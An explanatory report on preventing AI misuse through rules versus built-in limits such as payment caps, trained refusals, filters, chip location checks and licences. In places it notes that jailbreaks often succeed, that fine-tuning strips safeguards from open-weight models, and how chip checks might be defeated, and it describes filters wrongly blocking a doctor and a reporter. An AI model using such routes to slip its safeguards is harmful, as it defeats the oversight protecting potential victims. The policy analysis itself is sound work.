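# Rules and built-in limits against AI misuse: which harms software constraints can prevent

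## What a rule does and what a built-in limit does

Misuse of artificial intelligence is the deliberate use of an AI system to do something harmful that a law, a contract or a usage policy forbids. Governments and companies try to prevent it with two kinds of control. A rule, such as a usage policy against fraud, forbids an act and relies on people's compliance or on punishment afterwards. A built-in limit, such as a cap on what a program can pay out, is a feature of the system that makes the forbidden act fail or makes it harder, whatever the person intends. Most organisations use both, but people disagree about how much each can do.

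### One false invoice under two controls

Suppose an employer gives its staff an AI agent, a program built on a language model that can take actions such as sending payments. An accounts clerk invents a supplier, writes a $20,000 invoice and tells the agent to pay the money into his own account.

Suppose the company has only a rule that staff may not pay an invoice without a purchase order. The agent has full access to the bank account, so if the clerk tells it to pay such an invoice, the money leaves. The rule can only deter the clerk beforehand or help the company act weeks later. To be deterred, he has to know the rule and expect that somebody will compare invoices with orders, trace the payment to him and not to the colleague whose login he used, and have him dismissed or prosecuted. If he expects all that, he probably never tries, even if the company's auditors aren't checking. If he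 is honest, the rule hardly needs auditors. But if he thinks he can get away with it, the company recovers its money late or not at all.

If the agent can pay at most $5,000 at a time, and only to approved suppliers, the same instruction fails even if the clerk has never read the policy, or has read it and does not care.

Where this limit sits matters a good deal. Fireblocks, a company that sells software for holding and moving digital assets, warns in its documentation that its payment agent has no cap in its code, either per payment or per period. Separate policy rules outside the agent enforce the caps, and the account balance is a hard ceiling on what the agent can spend. An instruction that misleads the agent therefore does not change the cap. CPA Practice Advisor's *The Biggest Risk in Agentic Commerce Is Unauthorized Autonomous Spend* likewise argues that a company should enforce a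 spending threshold at the moment of the transaction rather than leave it in a policy document. Companies seem to be moving this way. PYMNTS's *Businesses Move to Rein In AI in the Shift to Autonomous Finance* reports that they are giving each agent its own identity, access rights and permissions, much as they would a human employee.

A limit like this can still fail, though in different ways from a rule. If the clerk conspires with a real supplier, already on the list, who sends a false bill for $4,900, the payment goes through even though the limit is working as designed. The rule forbids false invoices, but the limit covers only amounts and payees, because a payment system can check those and can't tell whether a bill is false. The limit also blocks some honest payments. A $20,000 bill for an emergency repair fails until a manager steps in, whereas a person applying the rule would have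 paid it. Someone also has to keep the limit in place. If the finance director raises the cap to clear a year-end backlog and forgets to lower it, the company is again relying on the clerk's honesty.

In practice, rules and built-in limits support each other. Fortune (2026) describes a design for shopping agents in which the retailer checks each purchase against a signed record of what the customer authorised. This check is a built-in limit, so a ban on buying stops the sale even if the agent has wider access to the account. The retailer's system then records the agent, the rule it applied, the time and the outcome, which provides the evidence needed to enforce rules.

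### Misuse, accident and malfunction

The clerk's fraud is misuse because a person chose it. If the agent had misread a genuine invoice and paid it twice, that would have been an accident. If it had made up a supplier without being asked, the fault would have been in the agent's own behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line. It separates malicious use, which includes fraud, cyberattacks, manipulation and help with biological or chemical weapons, from malfunctions, which include unreliability and the loss of human control over a system. A third category, systemic risks, covers the effects of wide adoption on jobs and human autonomy.

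A payment cap stops a thief, a misread instruction and a runaway agent alike, so it is easy to forget that these are separate problems. By contrast, a rule backed by the threat of dismissal can influence a clerk but not software. So evidence that a control contains a misbehaving model is weak evidence that it will hold against a person who studies it, looks for its gaps and tries again the next day. This report covers only misuse by such a person.

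### Where the distinction comes from

Lawyers drew this distinction in the 1990s, while debating how to govern the internet. In *Lex Informatica*, Reidenberg (1998) argued that technical capabilities and design choices impose rules on a network's users, as governments do, and that policymakers should recognise and encourage these technical rules. A year later, the law professor Lawrence Lessig popularised the idea in his book *Code and Other Laws of Cyberspace*. In *Regulation by Software*, Grimmelmann (2005) names Reidenberg as Lessig's most important precursor.

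Lessig says four things regulate behaviour: law, social norms, the market and architecture, by which he means the physical world as people find it or build it. On the internet, software plays the part of architecture. *Code 2.0* (Lessig, 2006) uses smoking as an example. The law forbids sales to the young, norms require a passenger to ask before smoking in someone else's car, and the market sets a price. The cigarette itself also constrains the smoker, because nicotine makes it hard to stop and a strong smell rules out certain rooms. All four also constrain the clerk, through the law of fraud, his colleagues' contempt, the price of a convincing forgery, and the cap.

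On this account, architecture differs from law in three ways that matter for AI. First, it takes effect at once, whereas legal punishment comes after the act. As *The Law of the Horse* (Lessig, 1999) puts it, "one doesn't walk through a brick wall only to be punished later on". Second, it doesn't need the cooperation, or even the awareness, of the person it constrains. A lock keeps out a thief who hasn't noticed it, but a secret law deters nobody. Third, it takes effect without anyone enforcing it, whereas a law depends on police, prosecutors and courts, each of which can decline to act.

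Lessig sees drawbacks as well as advantages in self-execution. His example is American nuclear missiles, which crews in the silos had to launch when ordered or face court-martial. Tests showed the army that it could not count on the crews to obey. Wiring every missile to a single button on the President's desk would have been more reliable, but it would also have removed the last people who could refuse. A built-in limit also removes human judgement, and whether that is good depends on whose judgement it removes and who controls the limit.

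He also does not think that architecture has to be absolute. A door constrains a burglar even though he can break it down. Law often requires built-in limits and protects them. The American Audio Home Recording Act made manufacturers fit digital recorders with a chip that degraded copies of copies. In 1998 Congress went further and banned tools designed mainly to defeat the technical locks on copyrighted works, a rule meant solely to keep a built-in limit in place. Governments do not always enforce the limits they require. When American regulators required automatic seatbelts in new cars, some drivers disabled them. The government could have punished those drivers but judged that doing so would be too politically damaging.

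Cohen (2023) treats Reidenberg's article and Lessig's book as founding texts and calls Lessig's scheme a "simple, flat taxonomy". That flatness is a drawback for AI because a payment cap, a content filter and a chatbot's tendency to decline certain requests would all count as architecture, even though different people can overcome them by different means.

### Weights, fine-tuning and hosting

Much of that difference depends on who holds the model. A language model is a network of simple processing units, and the strength of each connection between two units is a number called a weight. Developers train the network by showing it large amounts of text and adjusting the weights whenever its output is wrong. The finished model is essentially a large file of weights, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run it.

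Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller set of examples. Developers use it to turn a raw text predictor into a helpful assistant, and other people use it to teach a model the vocabulary of their trade. It can also remove limits that the developer built in.

Ordinary users of a hosted model such as ChatGPT send requests to computers that the developer or a contracted provider controls, and never have access to the weights. The provider can inspect inputs and outputs, keep logs, close accounts, and quickly add new safeguards for everyone. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues credit such models with large benefits for research and commerce, especially where money is short, but also note the risks. Nobody can recall a released model, its safeguards are easier to remove, and people can run it without being monitored.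 Lessig had described a similar pattern in software long before, writing that when users can read and alter the code, a government finds it harder to hide a restriction there and users find it easier to disable one.

Some cases fall in between. If the clerk's employer runs an open-weight model on its own servers, the company's engineers can change the model's weights, but the clerk has no more access to them than a user of a hosted model does.

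### A scale of controls

It is more useful, then, to ask who can undo each control and what they need to do so. The table shows how seven kinds of control apply to the false invoice, from one that anybody can defy to one that requires physical access to undo.

| Control | In the clerk's company | Who can undo it | With what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | A policy against paying invoices without a purchase order | Anyone | A decision to disobey |
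| Rule with logging | The same policy, plus a record of every instruction to the agent | Anyone who will risk discovery | Disobedience, and perhaps a colleague's login |
| Trained refusal | A model that declines to pay invoices that look forged | A user; anyone who holds the weights | A request that the model misjudges; fine-tuning |
| Filter | A separate program that inspects requests and replies and blocks some | A user; whoever runs the system | A request that the filter misjudges; a change of settings |
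| Permission or access limit | Credentials that cover $5,000 and listed suppliers | An administrator, or a thief with an administrator's login | A change of settings |
| Missing capability | An agent with no connection to the bank | Whoever can add to the system | A new connection or, where the model lacks knowledge, new data and training |
| Physical limit | Payments that need a device kept in a safe | Someone on the premises | The combination, or a drill |

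Safety engineers have long ranked controls similarly, with physical changes above instructions. The ranking here is rough and based on how much effort it usually takes to undo a control, not on how much harm the control prevents. An administrator can connect an agent to a bank in an afternoon, while an outsider may need weeks to get past a good filter.

How much a control restricts someone also depends on their role. A clerk cannot exceed the payment cap, but the finance director can change it on a settings page. Whether a limit prevents misuse therefore depends on who might misuse the system. Prevention is harder when the customer itself wants the restriction removed, as in the dispute over military use of commercial models.

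Confirming that a model lacks a capability is harder than the table suggests. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data so the model never learns it. Bengio and colleagues report that this works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrow behaviours, and that sorting data at that scale is costly and prone to error. Developers can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" a subject, but current methods are often fragile. A capability that seems to be missing may only be suppressed, in which case the control belongs higher up the table, next to trained refusal.

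Trained refusal has features of both a rule and a built-in limit. Developers produce it by having people rate the model's answers and adjusting the weights towards the answers that score well, then by collecting attacks that succeed and training the model to resist them. The resulting habit ships with the product and, like a lock, operates before the act, even on users who have never read the usage policy. But the model can still produce the forbidden answer. Whether it declines depends on how it classifies the request, so a clerk with a false invoice has roughly the same task as he would with a human cashier, which is to make the invoice look real. Lessig grouped constraints that depend on somebody's judgement with law, norms and the market rather than with architecture, but trained refusal is architecture that depends on a judgement.

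That judgement fails fairly often under attack. Bengio and colleagues cite a project that gathered more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. They find that attacks have become harder but still describe the success rate as relatively high. The model's judgement can, however, catch cases that no cap can. The $4,900 bill from an approved supplier passes every numerical test, but a model that reads the paperwork might detect that the supplier has billed twice for the same work.

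There are three main views on where to put the effort. The first is to build limits into the system wherever possible, because rules least restrain the people most set on misuse. The second is to rely on rules, contracts and courts, because whether something is misuse usually depends on its purpose and circumstances, which people can judge and software mostly cannot detect. The third is to protect the places where the harm would be done, such as banks, inboxes and laboratories that fill DNA orders, and to put several imperfect controls in the way, because some capable models will always be in the hands of people who have removed the built-in limits.

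## The case for building the limit into the system

People who prefer built-in limits doubt punishment because it comes late and works only if somebody catches the offender. The law professor Edward Cheng (2006), in *Structural Laws and the Puzzle of Regulating Behavior*, asks readers to imagine that the American post office collects letters in open wicker baskets and that nosy neighbours keep reading them. Congress could raise the penalty for stealing mail, and the police could watch a few baskets, but there would be far more baskets than officers. A steel box with a hinged opening would prevent most of the snooping, because few neighbours would bother to break into one. Cheng calls the first approach fiat and the second structure, which works "by making the undesirable behavior less profitable or more troublesome".

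Fiat depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. Research that Cheng cites suggests that certainty of detection matters far more than the severity of the sentence, and that deterrence weakens quickly as the odds of punishment fall. In a conditioning experiment on pigeons, a 50 per cent chance of punishment had some effect and a 10 per cent chance almost none, though this is only weak evidence about people. AI probably lowers the odds of detection. The clerk with the false invoice has to prepare each forgery himself, but an agent could submit thousands overnight, faster than any team of reviewers could read them. Payment software with a built-in cap checks every invoice before the money moves, at almost no extra cost.

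Cheng's best numbers come from American income tax. Employers deduct tax from wages before paying employees. Banks and companies report the interest and dividends they pay, but the taxpayer has to pay the tax. Farmers and other self-employed people mostly declare their own income. The Internal Revenue Service estimated what share of the tax on each kind of income it lost to evasion and error, using data from 1985, 1988 and 1992.

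| Income | Main obstacle to evasion | Share of tax lost |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | The employer deducts the tax | Under 1% |
| Interest | The bank reports the payment | 2–3% |
| Dividends | The company reports the payment | 7–10% |
| Farming | Audits and penalties | 31–32% |
| Other self-employment | Audits and penalties | 32–35% |

Tax evasion is a crime in every row of the table. As Charles Davenport, a professor whom Cheng quotes, told a committee of Congress, "compliance is the highest where voluntarism is the least relied upon". The comparison doesn't prove that deduction causes the difference, because self-employed people also tend to keep looser records and might pay less under any system. But Cheng also points to countries where compliance improved dramatically after the government introduced deduction at source, which record-keeping does not explain as easily. Deduction also lets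 the government supervise employers instead of every worker. The AI industry is similar in that a few developers and chip designers serve millions of users.

Speed limits show what happens without such a barrier. On the New Jersey Turnpike in July 1993, at most 5.8 per cent of drivers kept to the limit. When nearly everyone speeds, police officers choose whom to stop, and Cheng worries that they choose arbitrarily or by race. He also suspects that weak enforcement sometimes suits legislators, because a speed limit pleases insurers while lax policing placates carmakers. A device that held every car to the limit would force legislators to decide. Such a barrier applies to everyone and does not depend on officials choosing to enforce it.

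### People whom punishment does not deter

Cheng writes about ordinary people who commit small offences. He expects determined offenders, such as mail thieves who bring a blowtorch, to get through, but he hopes structural limits will leave few enough offenders for the police to handle. His tax figures are therefore weak evidence about whether such limits would stop somebody who wants to use an AI model to plan a massacre.

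An attacker who expects to die, or who works from a country that will not extradite him, has no reason to fear prison. A barrier can still limit what he achieves without changing his mind. Cheng mentions a study of New York buses, where robberies fell after passengers began paying with tokens, because the drivers carried less cash.

The value of a built-in limit depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. A bank would be very happy with a limit that stopped 99 of every 100 attempts at fraud, but if a limit stopped 99 of every 100 attempts to start an epidemic, the remaining one could still kill a great many people. The best evidence for built-in limits therefore comes from common, small offences, although the limits are most needed against rare, catastrophic ones.

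The legal scholar Roger Brownsword (2019), in *Law, Technology and Society*, calls the general idea technological management, in which designers build measures into products, processes and places to do work that rules used to do. He calls these measures non-normative because they change what people can do without telling them what they ought to do. Brownsword (2015) had predicted, in *In the year 2061*, that technological management would by then be a significant instrument of regulation alongside law, morals and social norms.

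Brownsword, though, asks whether technological management is acceptable even where it is effective, and wants the rule of law to restrain those who use it as it restrains those who make rules. Cheng takes up some of the same worries. People may never protest against a limit they don't notice, and some philosophers count the ability to break the law as a freedom in itself. Cheng answers the first worry by calling for more openness about what the government has built in, and concedes on the second that wider use of structure would require a shift in democratic values. The second worry seems weaker for AI misuse, since few people would defend a freedom to commit fraud.

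### Limits that come with a proof

A filter that has stopped every attack so far may still fail tomorrow, so some researchers want limits that are mathematically proven to hold. The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the boldest version of this proposal in *Provably safe systems* (2023), subtitled "the only path to controllable AGI". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Their method relies on the fact that a proof can be easy to check even when it is very hard to find. A powerful AI that nobody trusts could write a program and a proof that the program meets certain requirements. A small, simple checker would then check each line of the proof, and the program would run only if every line followed. They want hardware to work the same way, with each device verifying that an action meets a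 written specification before carrying it out.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse, Tegmark, Omohundro and colleagues, divides the task of guaranteeing safety into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification, provided the world model is right. The certificate may be a strict proof or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

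For the payment agent, the world model would describe how instructions change bank balances, and the specification would forbid payments above $5,000 or to unlisted suppliers. A proof could then show that no instruction can make the agent break these rules. This would improve on testing, which can only cover the instructions somebody thought of. But a proof covers only what the specification mentions, so the agent would still pay the false $4,900 bill. To prevent that, somebody would have to define a false bill in terms the payment system can check, and for many kinds of misuse nobody knows how to write such a definition.

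The British research agency ARIA has since put £59 million into a programme under Dalrymple to develop these methods. Engineers already have proofs for smaller systems. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved that seL4, the core of an operating system, does what its specification requires. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code. The proof took roughly 20 person-years and assumed that the processor works correctly. A large language model has billions of weights, and its specification would also have to describe the people, computers and laboratories that its effects depend on.

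Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that most of the threats people fear from AI involve physical systems too complex to model well enough for a strong proof. Dalrymple and colleagues can reply that they never claimed their certificate would hold outside its world model. That answers the logical objection but not the practical one, since a proof about a poor model of biology would protect nobody from a pathogen. The proposals look strongest for narrow, simple systems such as payment caps and chips.

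### A chip that shows roughly where it is

The United States restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, largely through licences and shipping papers, which can be falsified. El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) reports that American authorities arrested a man on 1 October 2026 and accuse him of sending servers worth more than $300 million to China with documents for Malaysia and Singapore. It also describes a remedy under discussion in Washington, ping-based location verification, which measures how long a signal takes to travel between a chip and reference servers around the world.

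In a secure version of the check, the server sends the chip a new random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature. The server can verify the signature without knowing the secret key, and because the number is new, nobody can have recorded the answer in advance. The server also measures how long the reply took.

Suppose it took 10 milliseconds (ms). No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km per millisecond, and the signal had to go there and back:

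distance ≤ (300 km per ms × 10 ms) ÷ 2 = 1,500 km

The chip is probably much closer, because light travels about a third more slowly in optical fibre and the chip needs time to sign. But 1,500 km is the upper limit regardless of connection quality, because a slow network can only make a chip look farther away than it is.

Whether this is useful depends on where the server is. If it is in Singapore, a 10 ms reply rules out mainland China, since even Hainan, an island off China's south coast, is almost 2,000 km away. A 20 ms reply does not, because the chip could be up to 3,000 km away. If the server is in Hanoi, less than 200 km from the Chinese border, neither reply rules out mainland China. Using several servers narrows the area, because the chip must lie within all their circles.

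A fast reply shows that whatever holds the chip's secret key was inside the circle at that moment. If the key has never left the chip, the chip was there too. The reply does not show who was using the chip or what for. A firm in Shenzhen can rent a chip in Malaysia over the internet without changing the location result, and the reply is the same whether the chip is being used to design a vaccine or to write fraudulent emails. If a chip does not reply, it may be in China or in storage, and someone has to check in person.

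The location check is therefore more like the bank's report to the tax office than the employer's deduction. It makes an offence easier to discover, but officials still have to act.

### What Nvidia and Congress have done

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips in question, already offers part of this in a monitoring service called Fleet Intelligence. A program on the customer's server collects measurements from each chip, signed with a certificate on the chip, and an Nvidia service compares them with the expected values daily or on request. This check shows that the chip is genuine and that nobody has tampered with its configuration. The check works on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations but not on the older Hopper chips, which include the H200, the most advanced model that Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell to China. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI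 GPUs in Southeast Asia*, the software also estimates a chip's location from operating data and network delays, but Nvidia does not automatically receive that estimate from every customer.

When Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software was new and voluntary, Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the software for "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI computing power) outside the United States. It said the software covered more than 100,000 chips, a modest number given that Nvidia runs several hundred thousand in its own cloud service. The requirement doesn't cover shell companies that buy chips to resell them, the buyers who worry Congress most, because they are not neoclouds.

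The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would go further. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The signed reports from Fleet Intelligence make it hard to believe that tracking is outright infeasible, at least for the newer chips.

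By early December 2026, key legislators had agreed to put the bill into the annual defence package, which Congress had still to pass, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The bill would require the Commerce Department to mandate a way of tracking or counting advanced chips abroad, but not necessarily the timed signal. The March 2026 committee version, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), also allows periodic on-site audits and leaves the choice to the department. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, as they are for nuclear material. The Commerce Secretary could also waive some of the rules if they threatened American competitiveness, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

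So an official could still ignore violations, though in a different office. Cheng's tax history suggests that this is common. Congress required tax withholding on interest and dividends in 1982 and repealed the requirement a year later, after the financial industry lobbied against it. The opponents were mostly middlemen, who could object to the cost without defending tax evasion.

The bill would also leave a smuggled chip running. Foster plans to propose something stricter next year. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), it would require a licence to operate an advanced chip, and each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. This requirement would be closer to the employer's deduction, because an unlicensed chip would fail without anybody having to find it. *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (Kulp, Gonzales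 and colleagues, 2024) examined a similar licence and also a "fixed set", which lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with a chosen group of others, to stop people from quietly combining small batches of chips into a large training cluster. Such limits restrict how much computing power a person can use but, like the location check, cannot detect what it is used for.

Limits built into chips also give someone the power to turn the chips off. Nvidia designed Fleet Intelligence without any means of disabling a chip, and Jacobs attributes this to customers' fear of back doors. A foreign hospital might reasonably hesitate to depend on hardware that the US government, or a thief with the right keys, could turn off.

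Critics add that a licence check makes unlicensed use impossible only for people with limited access to the chip, such as a customer who rents it for an hour. The owner has the chip in his building for years and can hire engineers to work on it, and the manufacturer controls the keys and could approve any use it liked. Supporters can accept this and still want the check, because training a large model takes thousands of chips, and an owner who has to spend weeks in a laboratory on each one will probably give up. But if all the chips share the same design weakness, he may need to work out how to defeat the check only once, and nobody can redesign the chips he already has.

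## The case for rules, contracts and courts

People who prefer rules to built-in limits argue that whether an act is misuse usually depends on who did it and why, so the decision should rest with people who can find out and who have to answer for their mistakes. A chip that needs a licence to run would shut down both for a smuggler and for a hospital whose licence lapsed over a weekend. An official applying a licensing law can hear what went wrong and give the hospital a few days' grace, and if the official refuses, the hospital can go to court. Legislators also write the law in public, and voters can remove them.

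### A doctor's question about poison

Lawyers distinguish precise commands, such as a speed limit of 100 km/h, from standards, which are open-ended commands such as a duty to drive with reasonable care. A law or a usage policy can contain both. Grimmelmann argues that software can apply only precise commands.

Grimmelmann rejects Lessig's grouping of software with architecture, because a programmer can draw much finer distinctions than a builder can. He imagines a virtual drinks machine that gives away all its cans if a customer pays with a dime during one five-minute stretch before dawn, on one particular Wednesday each month, and then presses the cola button three times within eight seconds. But the programmer has to settle every case beforehand, so a fact she didn't think of can't change the result, even if it would matter to a judge. A program must also allow or block an act when somebody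 attempts it, while a court can wait for evidence.

Suppose an emergency doctor is treating a patient who has swallowed two medicines. She asks a hosted model how much of the mixture would kill an adult, and a filter against help with poisoning blocks the question. A policy that forbids "helping to poison somebody" wouldn't prohibit her question, and nobody enforcing it sensibly would punish her, but when the filter blocks her she has nobody to explain this to. The developer may agree the next morning that the block was a mistake and change the filter, but that would be too late for her patient, who needed the answer that night.

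One reply is that programmers can write exceptions, which software's precision makes easy. The developer could give hospitals their own accounts with a looser filter. That would help this doctor if she was at work and logged in. It wouldn't help a doctor who stops at a road accident with only her own phone, or a vet, or a volunteer on a poisons helpline, until the developer thought to add exceptions for them too. A law that uses the word "reasonable" covers all of these people without having to list them.

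A more serious reply is that the argument dates from 2005, when a programmer had to spell out each condition. Lawyers long objected to automating legal decisions because legal language depends so heavily on context. Neural networks, which don't work by strict logic, weaken that objection. A language model can respond to the doctor's explanation, and developers can give it instructions that use open terms such as "reasonable". So it is no longer true that software can't apply standards at all. A narrower version of the argument still holds, because the model has only the text it is given, and a poisoner can type the same explanation as a doctor. A disciplinary panel could check the explanation by telephoning the hospital.

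Legal scholars call such limits "regulation by design", as in Karen Yeung's *Towards an Understanding of Regulation by Design* (2008). Critics say the practice is rigid, narrows people's choices and interferes with the rule of law. Those complaints apply mainly to hard limits, which users cannot override, but designers can also build softer ones. The model could warn the doctor, ask her to confirm that she is treating a patient, record her answer and then reply. Someone else could falsely confirm the same thing, but the lie would be on record and could later be punished under a rule. That may be adequate for a question about two common medicines, but not for one about growing a pathogen, because the punishment would come only after an epidemic.

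### Who made the decision

A court usually has to say which law it applied and why. Grimmelmann thinks that good law should let people predict how it will treat them and see who is responsible for it, and that software often does neither. He points to Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion. It played better than its programmers could, but it chose each move through millions of small calculations, and no programmer could fully explain the choice. Even with a simple program, users can see only that it allowed one action and blocked another, so they have to guess what the rule is. If the program treats one group of people worse than another, each person sees only their own case and may never find out.

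His more mundane examples involved copy protection. One electronic edition of the American Constitution could not be printed. Some iTunes customers found that songs they had bought stopped working when they moved abroad. Customers could not easily tell whether someone had intended these restrictions or had failed to foresee them.

AI makes responsibility harder to assign. Suppose a reporter who covers extremism asks a chatbot inside her newspaper's software to translate a recruiting leaflet, and it declines. The cause might be the model's training, a filter the developer runs, a setting chosen by the firm that sold the software, or a restriction her employer requested. She doesn't know whom to complain to, or whether a reporter at another paper would have got the translation. Grimmelmann describes the same difficulty with a web page's "not found" message, which may result from a fault at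 any of several points between the reader and the page.

Sometimes people don't notice a restriction. Tien argues in *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms* that this threatens the idea of law itself. People ordinarily think about a law when they decide how to act, and other people have to decide to enforce it, but architecture shapes the situation before anyone decides anything. In one of Tien's examples, closing the door of a phone booth strengthens the caller's claim to privacy under American constitutional law, so a government that ordered booths without doors would weaken a legal right, and few callers would realise it. A developer who removes a subject from a model's training data has a similar power. The reporter at least knows that the chatbot declined her request, but a user who gets a thin answer from a model that never learned the subject may not suspect that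 anyone left it out.

Built-in limits don't have to be secret. A developer can publish its criteria, say which filter blocked a request and let the user appeal. According to *Is Code Destined to Supersede Law?* (Ződi and Bódig, 2025), the legal theorist Mireille Hildebrandt wants designers to build ways of contesting decisions into such systems. But a full explanation also helps attackers. Grimmelmann observes that Deep Blue needed to be somewhat unpredictable, because opponents could otherwise have trained against it. A developer might reasonably tell the reporter everything about a filter for extremist leaflets but disclose little to anyone about a filter for biological weapons.

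Explanations would still leave open who should set the limit. Ződi and Bódig point out that in a modern state, lawmaking is itself subject to law. A legislature has to follow set procedures, and a constitutional court can strike down what it passes. A company that tightens a filter usually faces no comparable constraints. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) describes how companies come to have this role. Systems that read number plates often produce more alerts than police officers can follow up, so officers turn them off. Online, a platform may be able to trace offenders whom the authorities leave alone, so it blocks them itself. Technology companies therefore end up deciding what counts as hate speech or fake news, although no legislature has voted on their definitions.

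### Whalers, auctions and copied songs

Law can also leave people to follow their own customs until somebody complains to a court. Grimmelmann gives the example of whaling crews, whose customs for deciding which ship owned a harpooned whale varied with the species, the place and the equipment. As long as the crews were content, it didn't matter how a court would have ruled. Software that allocated whales would have applied its own rule every time, and crews who preferred another would have had to reverse the result.

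Judges see the people a bad law harms and can make exceptions, and prices move when a market works badly. A program gives bad results without any such signal, so the person who wrote it might never hear about them. This seems to be a problem for AI filters. A developer hears about a fraud that got through because the victim complains, but hears much less about a doctor who was refused an answer and looked elsewhere.

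Grimmelmann compares two uses of software as a regulator and finds that it suits online markets well, because the terms of a sale are simple and both buyer and seller want them to be clear. People can also work around the program where it falls short. eBay, for example, gave the winning bidder and the seller each other's email addresses and left them to arrange the shipping. When its site failed for two hours or more, it extended the affected auctions by a day, so a breakdown did little harm.

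Software is poorly suited to copy protection. American copyright law permits "fair use" of other people's work, such as quoting it in a review, and courts judge fairness case by case. A program that blocks copying can't make that judgment, and customers have strong reasons to get around it. He concedes that some lawyers find fair use so vague that they would welcome a precise rule, and that a shop stating its restrictions clearly treats buyers better than a record company whose discs fail without explanation in some players.

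The cap on the clerk's payment agent resembles the auction site, because its terms are simple, honest employees mostly benefit from it, and a manager can approve an exception. The filter on the doctor's chatbot, which covers questions about poisons, hacking or extremism, is closer to copy protection, because the same request can be lawful or unlawful and the person making it often has a good reason to persist. The case for rules is strong for this kind of filter but rather weak for payment caps.

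### Room to break the law

Some legal theorists object to built-in limits even when those limits match the law exactly. Ződi and Bódig argue that a command guides people only if they could disobey it. A golfer who sees a sign that says "keep to the path" must decide whether to obey, but has no such decision to make in a cart whose satellite navigation won't let it leave the path. Brownsword calls such limits non-normative for this reason. Lucy (2024), in *Legal Regulation, Technological Management and the Future of Human Agency*, asks whether people can remain full agents if technology increasingly takes over the functions of law.

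Custers gives a more practical reason for leaving people some room to break the law. Laws change constantly, and the European Union alone has adopted an average of about 1,200 regulations, 80 directives and 700 decisions a year since 1957. He compares legal change to evolution, in which small deviations in DNA produce variety and the best-adapted organisms survive. People who break a law, whether in protest or because nobody is watching, sometimes show that it has become unfair. If technology prevented every breach, legislators and courts would lose that evidence. He also worries about surveillance, citing the German legal scholar Timo Rademacher's point that surveillance technology used everywhere could detect any illegal conduct.

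Officials can decide not to enforce a law against people who are not its proper target, as they did with security researchers. The main American law against hacking dates from 1986, and for decades researchers worried that it made them criminals if, for example, they probed a hospital's website without permission, found a hole and reported it. In May 2022 the Department of Justice looked at what such researchers did and told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the law, though the statute itself hadn't changed. An AI model that refused every request to probe a system without written permission would have enforced the stricter reading, and officials would have had less good-faith research to consider.

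German law deliberately leaves drivers room to break traffic rules. A car may drive itself only if it can obey the traffic laws, but the driver must be able to override the system or switch it off at any time. A father with a badly injured child in the car can therefore exceed the speed limit and explain himself later, and German criminal law excuses some acts that avert a greater danger. The European Union similarly hesitated to require software to enforce copyright. In 2016 the European Commission proposed that platforms should use measures such as "effective content recognition technologies". The final directive, in 2019, dropped that sentence and added that it did not impose a general duty to monitor, though platforms may well filter uploads anyway.

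Custers concedes that the gap between law and behaviour can grow too wide, because people stop taking a law seriously when everybody breaks it. His argument also depends on the offence. Legislators may learn something from people who test websites without permission or copy songs for a friend, but nothing they could learn from someone trying to start an epidemic would justify allowing the attempt. The argument is therefore a good reason not to put hard limits on conduct that people still disagree is wrong, but it gives little reason to remove limits on mass murder.

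### Rules in use against AI misuse

The European Union's AI Act contains prohibitions that a programmer would struggle to encode. The practices banned under Article 5 since February 2025 include using AI to manipulate people in ways reasonably likely to cause significant harm, and scoring people on their social behaviour where this leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. Article 5 also bans software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils, except for medical or safety reasons. Whether an employer may install a given program can therefore depend on why the employer wants it, and that reason may not be evident from the program itself.

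The Act allows fines of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking these bans. A high maximum fine does not mean that regulators will impose fines often. Regulators are often small and underfunded, and each is confined to its own country and subject, while the companies they supervise can move across borders. But unlike the criminal law that did not worry the clerk, the bans apply to companies that sell or deploy AI as well as to people who use it, which is an advantage because a company is much easier to find than an anonymous user.

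AI developers also enforce rules of their own. Their usage policies forbid fraud and hacking, among other things, and they close the accounts of customers who break these rules. In November 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that two months earlier it had detected a group using Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations. It believed the Chinese state sponsored the group. In the ten days after detecting the group, Anthropic closed its accounts as it identified them and warned the organisations affected. The group had succeeded against a small number of its targets.

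This case shows most of the weaknesses of rules. The response came after some of the harm, and the offenders were apparently in a country unlikely to hand them over. Anthropic could find them only because it runs the model and can examine how customers use it, which is a built-in feature of a hosted service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own computers, no company would have had accounts to close. Besides punishing the group, the closures interrupted a campaign under way, and the investigation produced warnings for the victims, which a filter that silently blocked one request would not have done.

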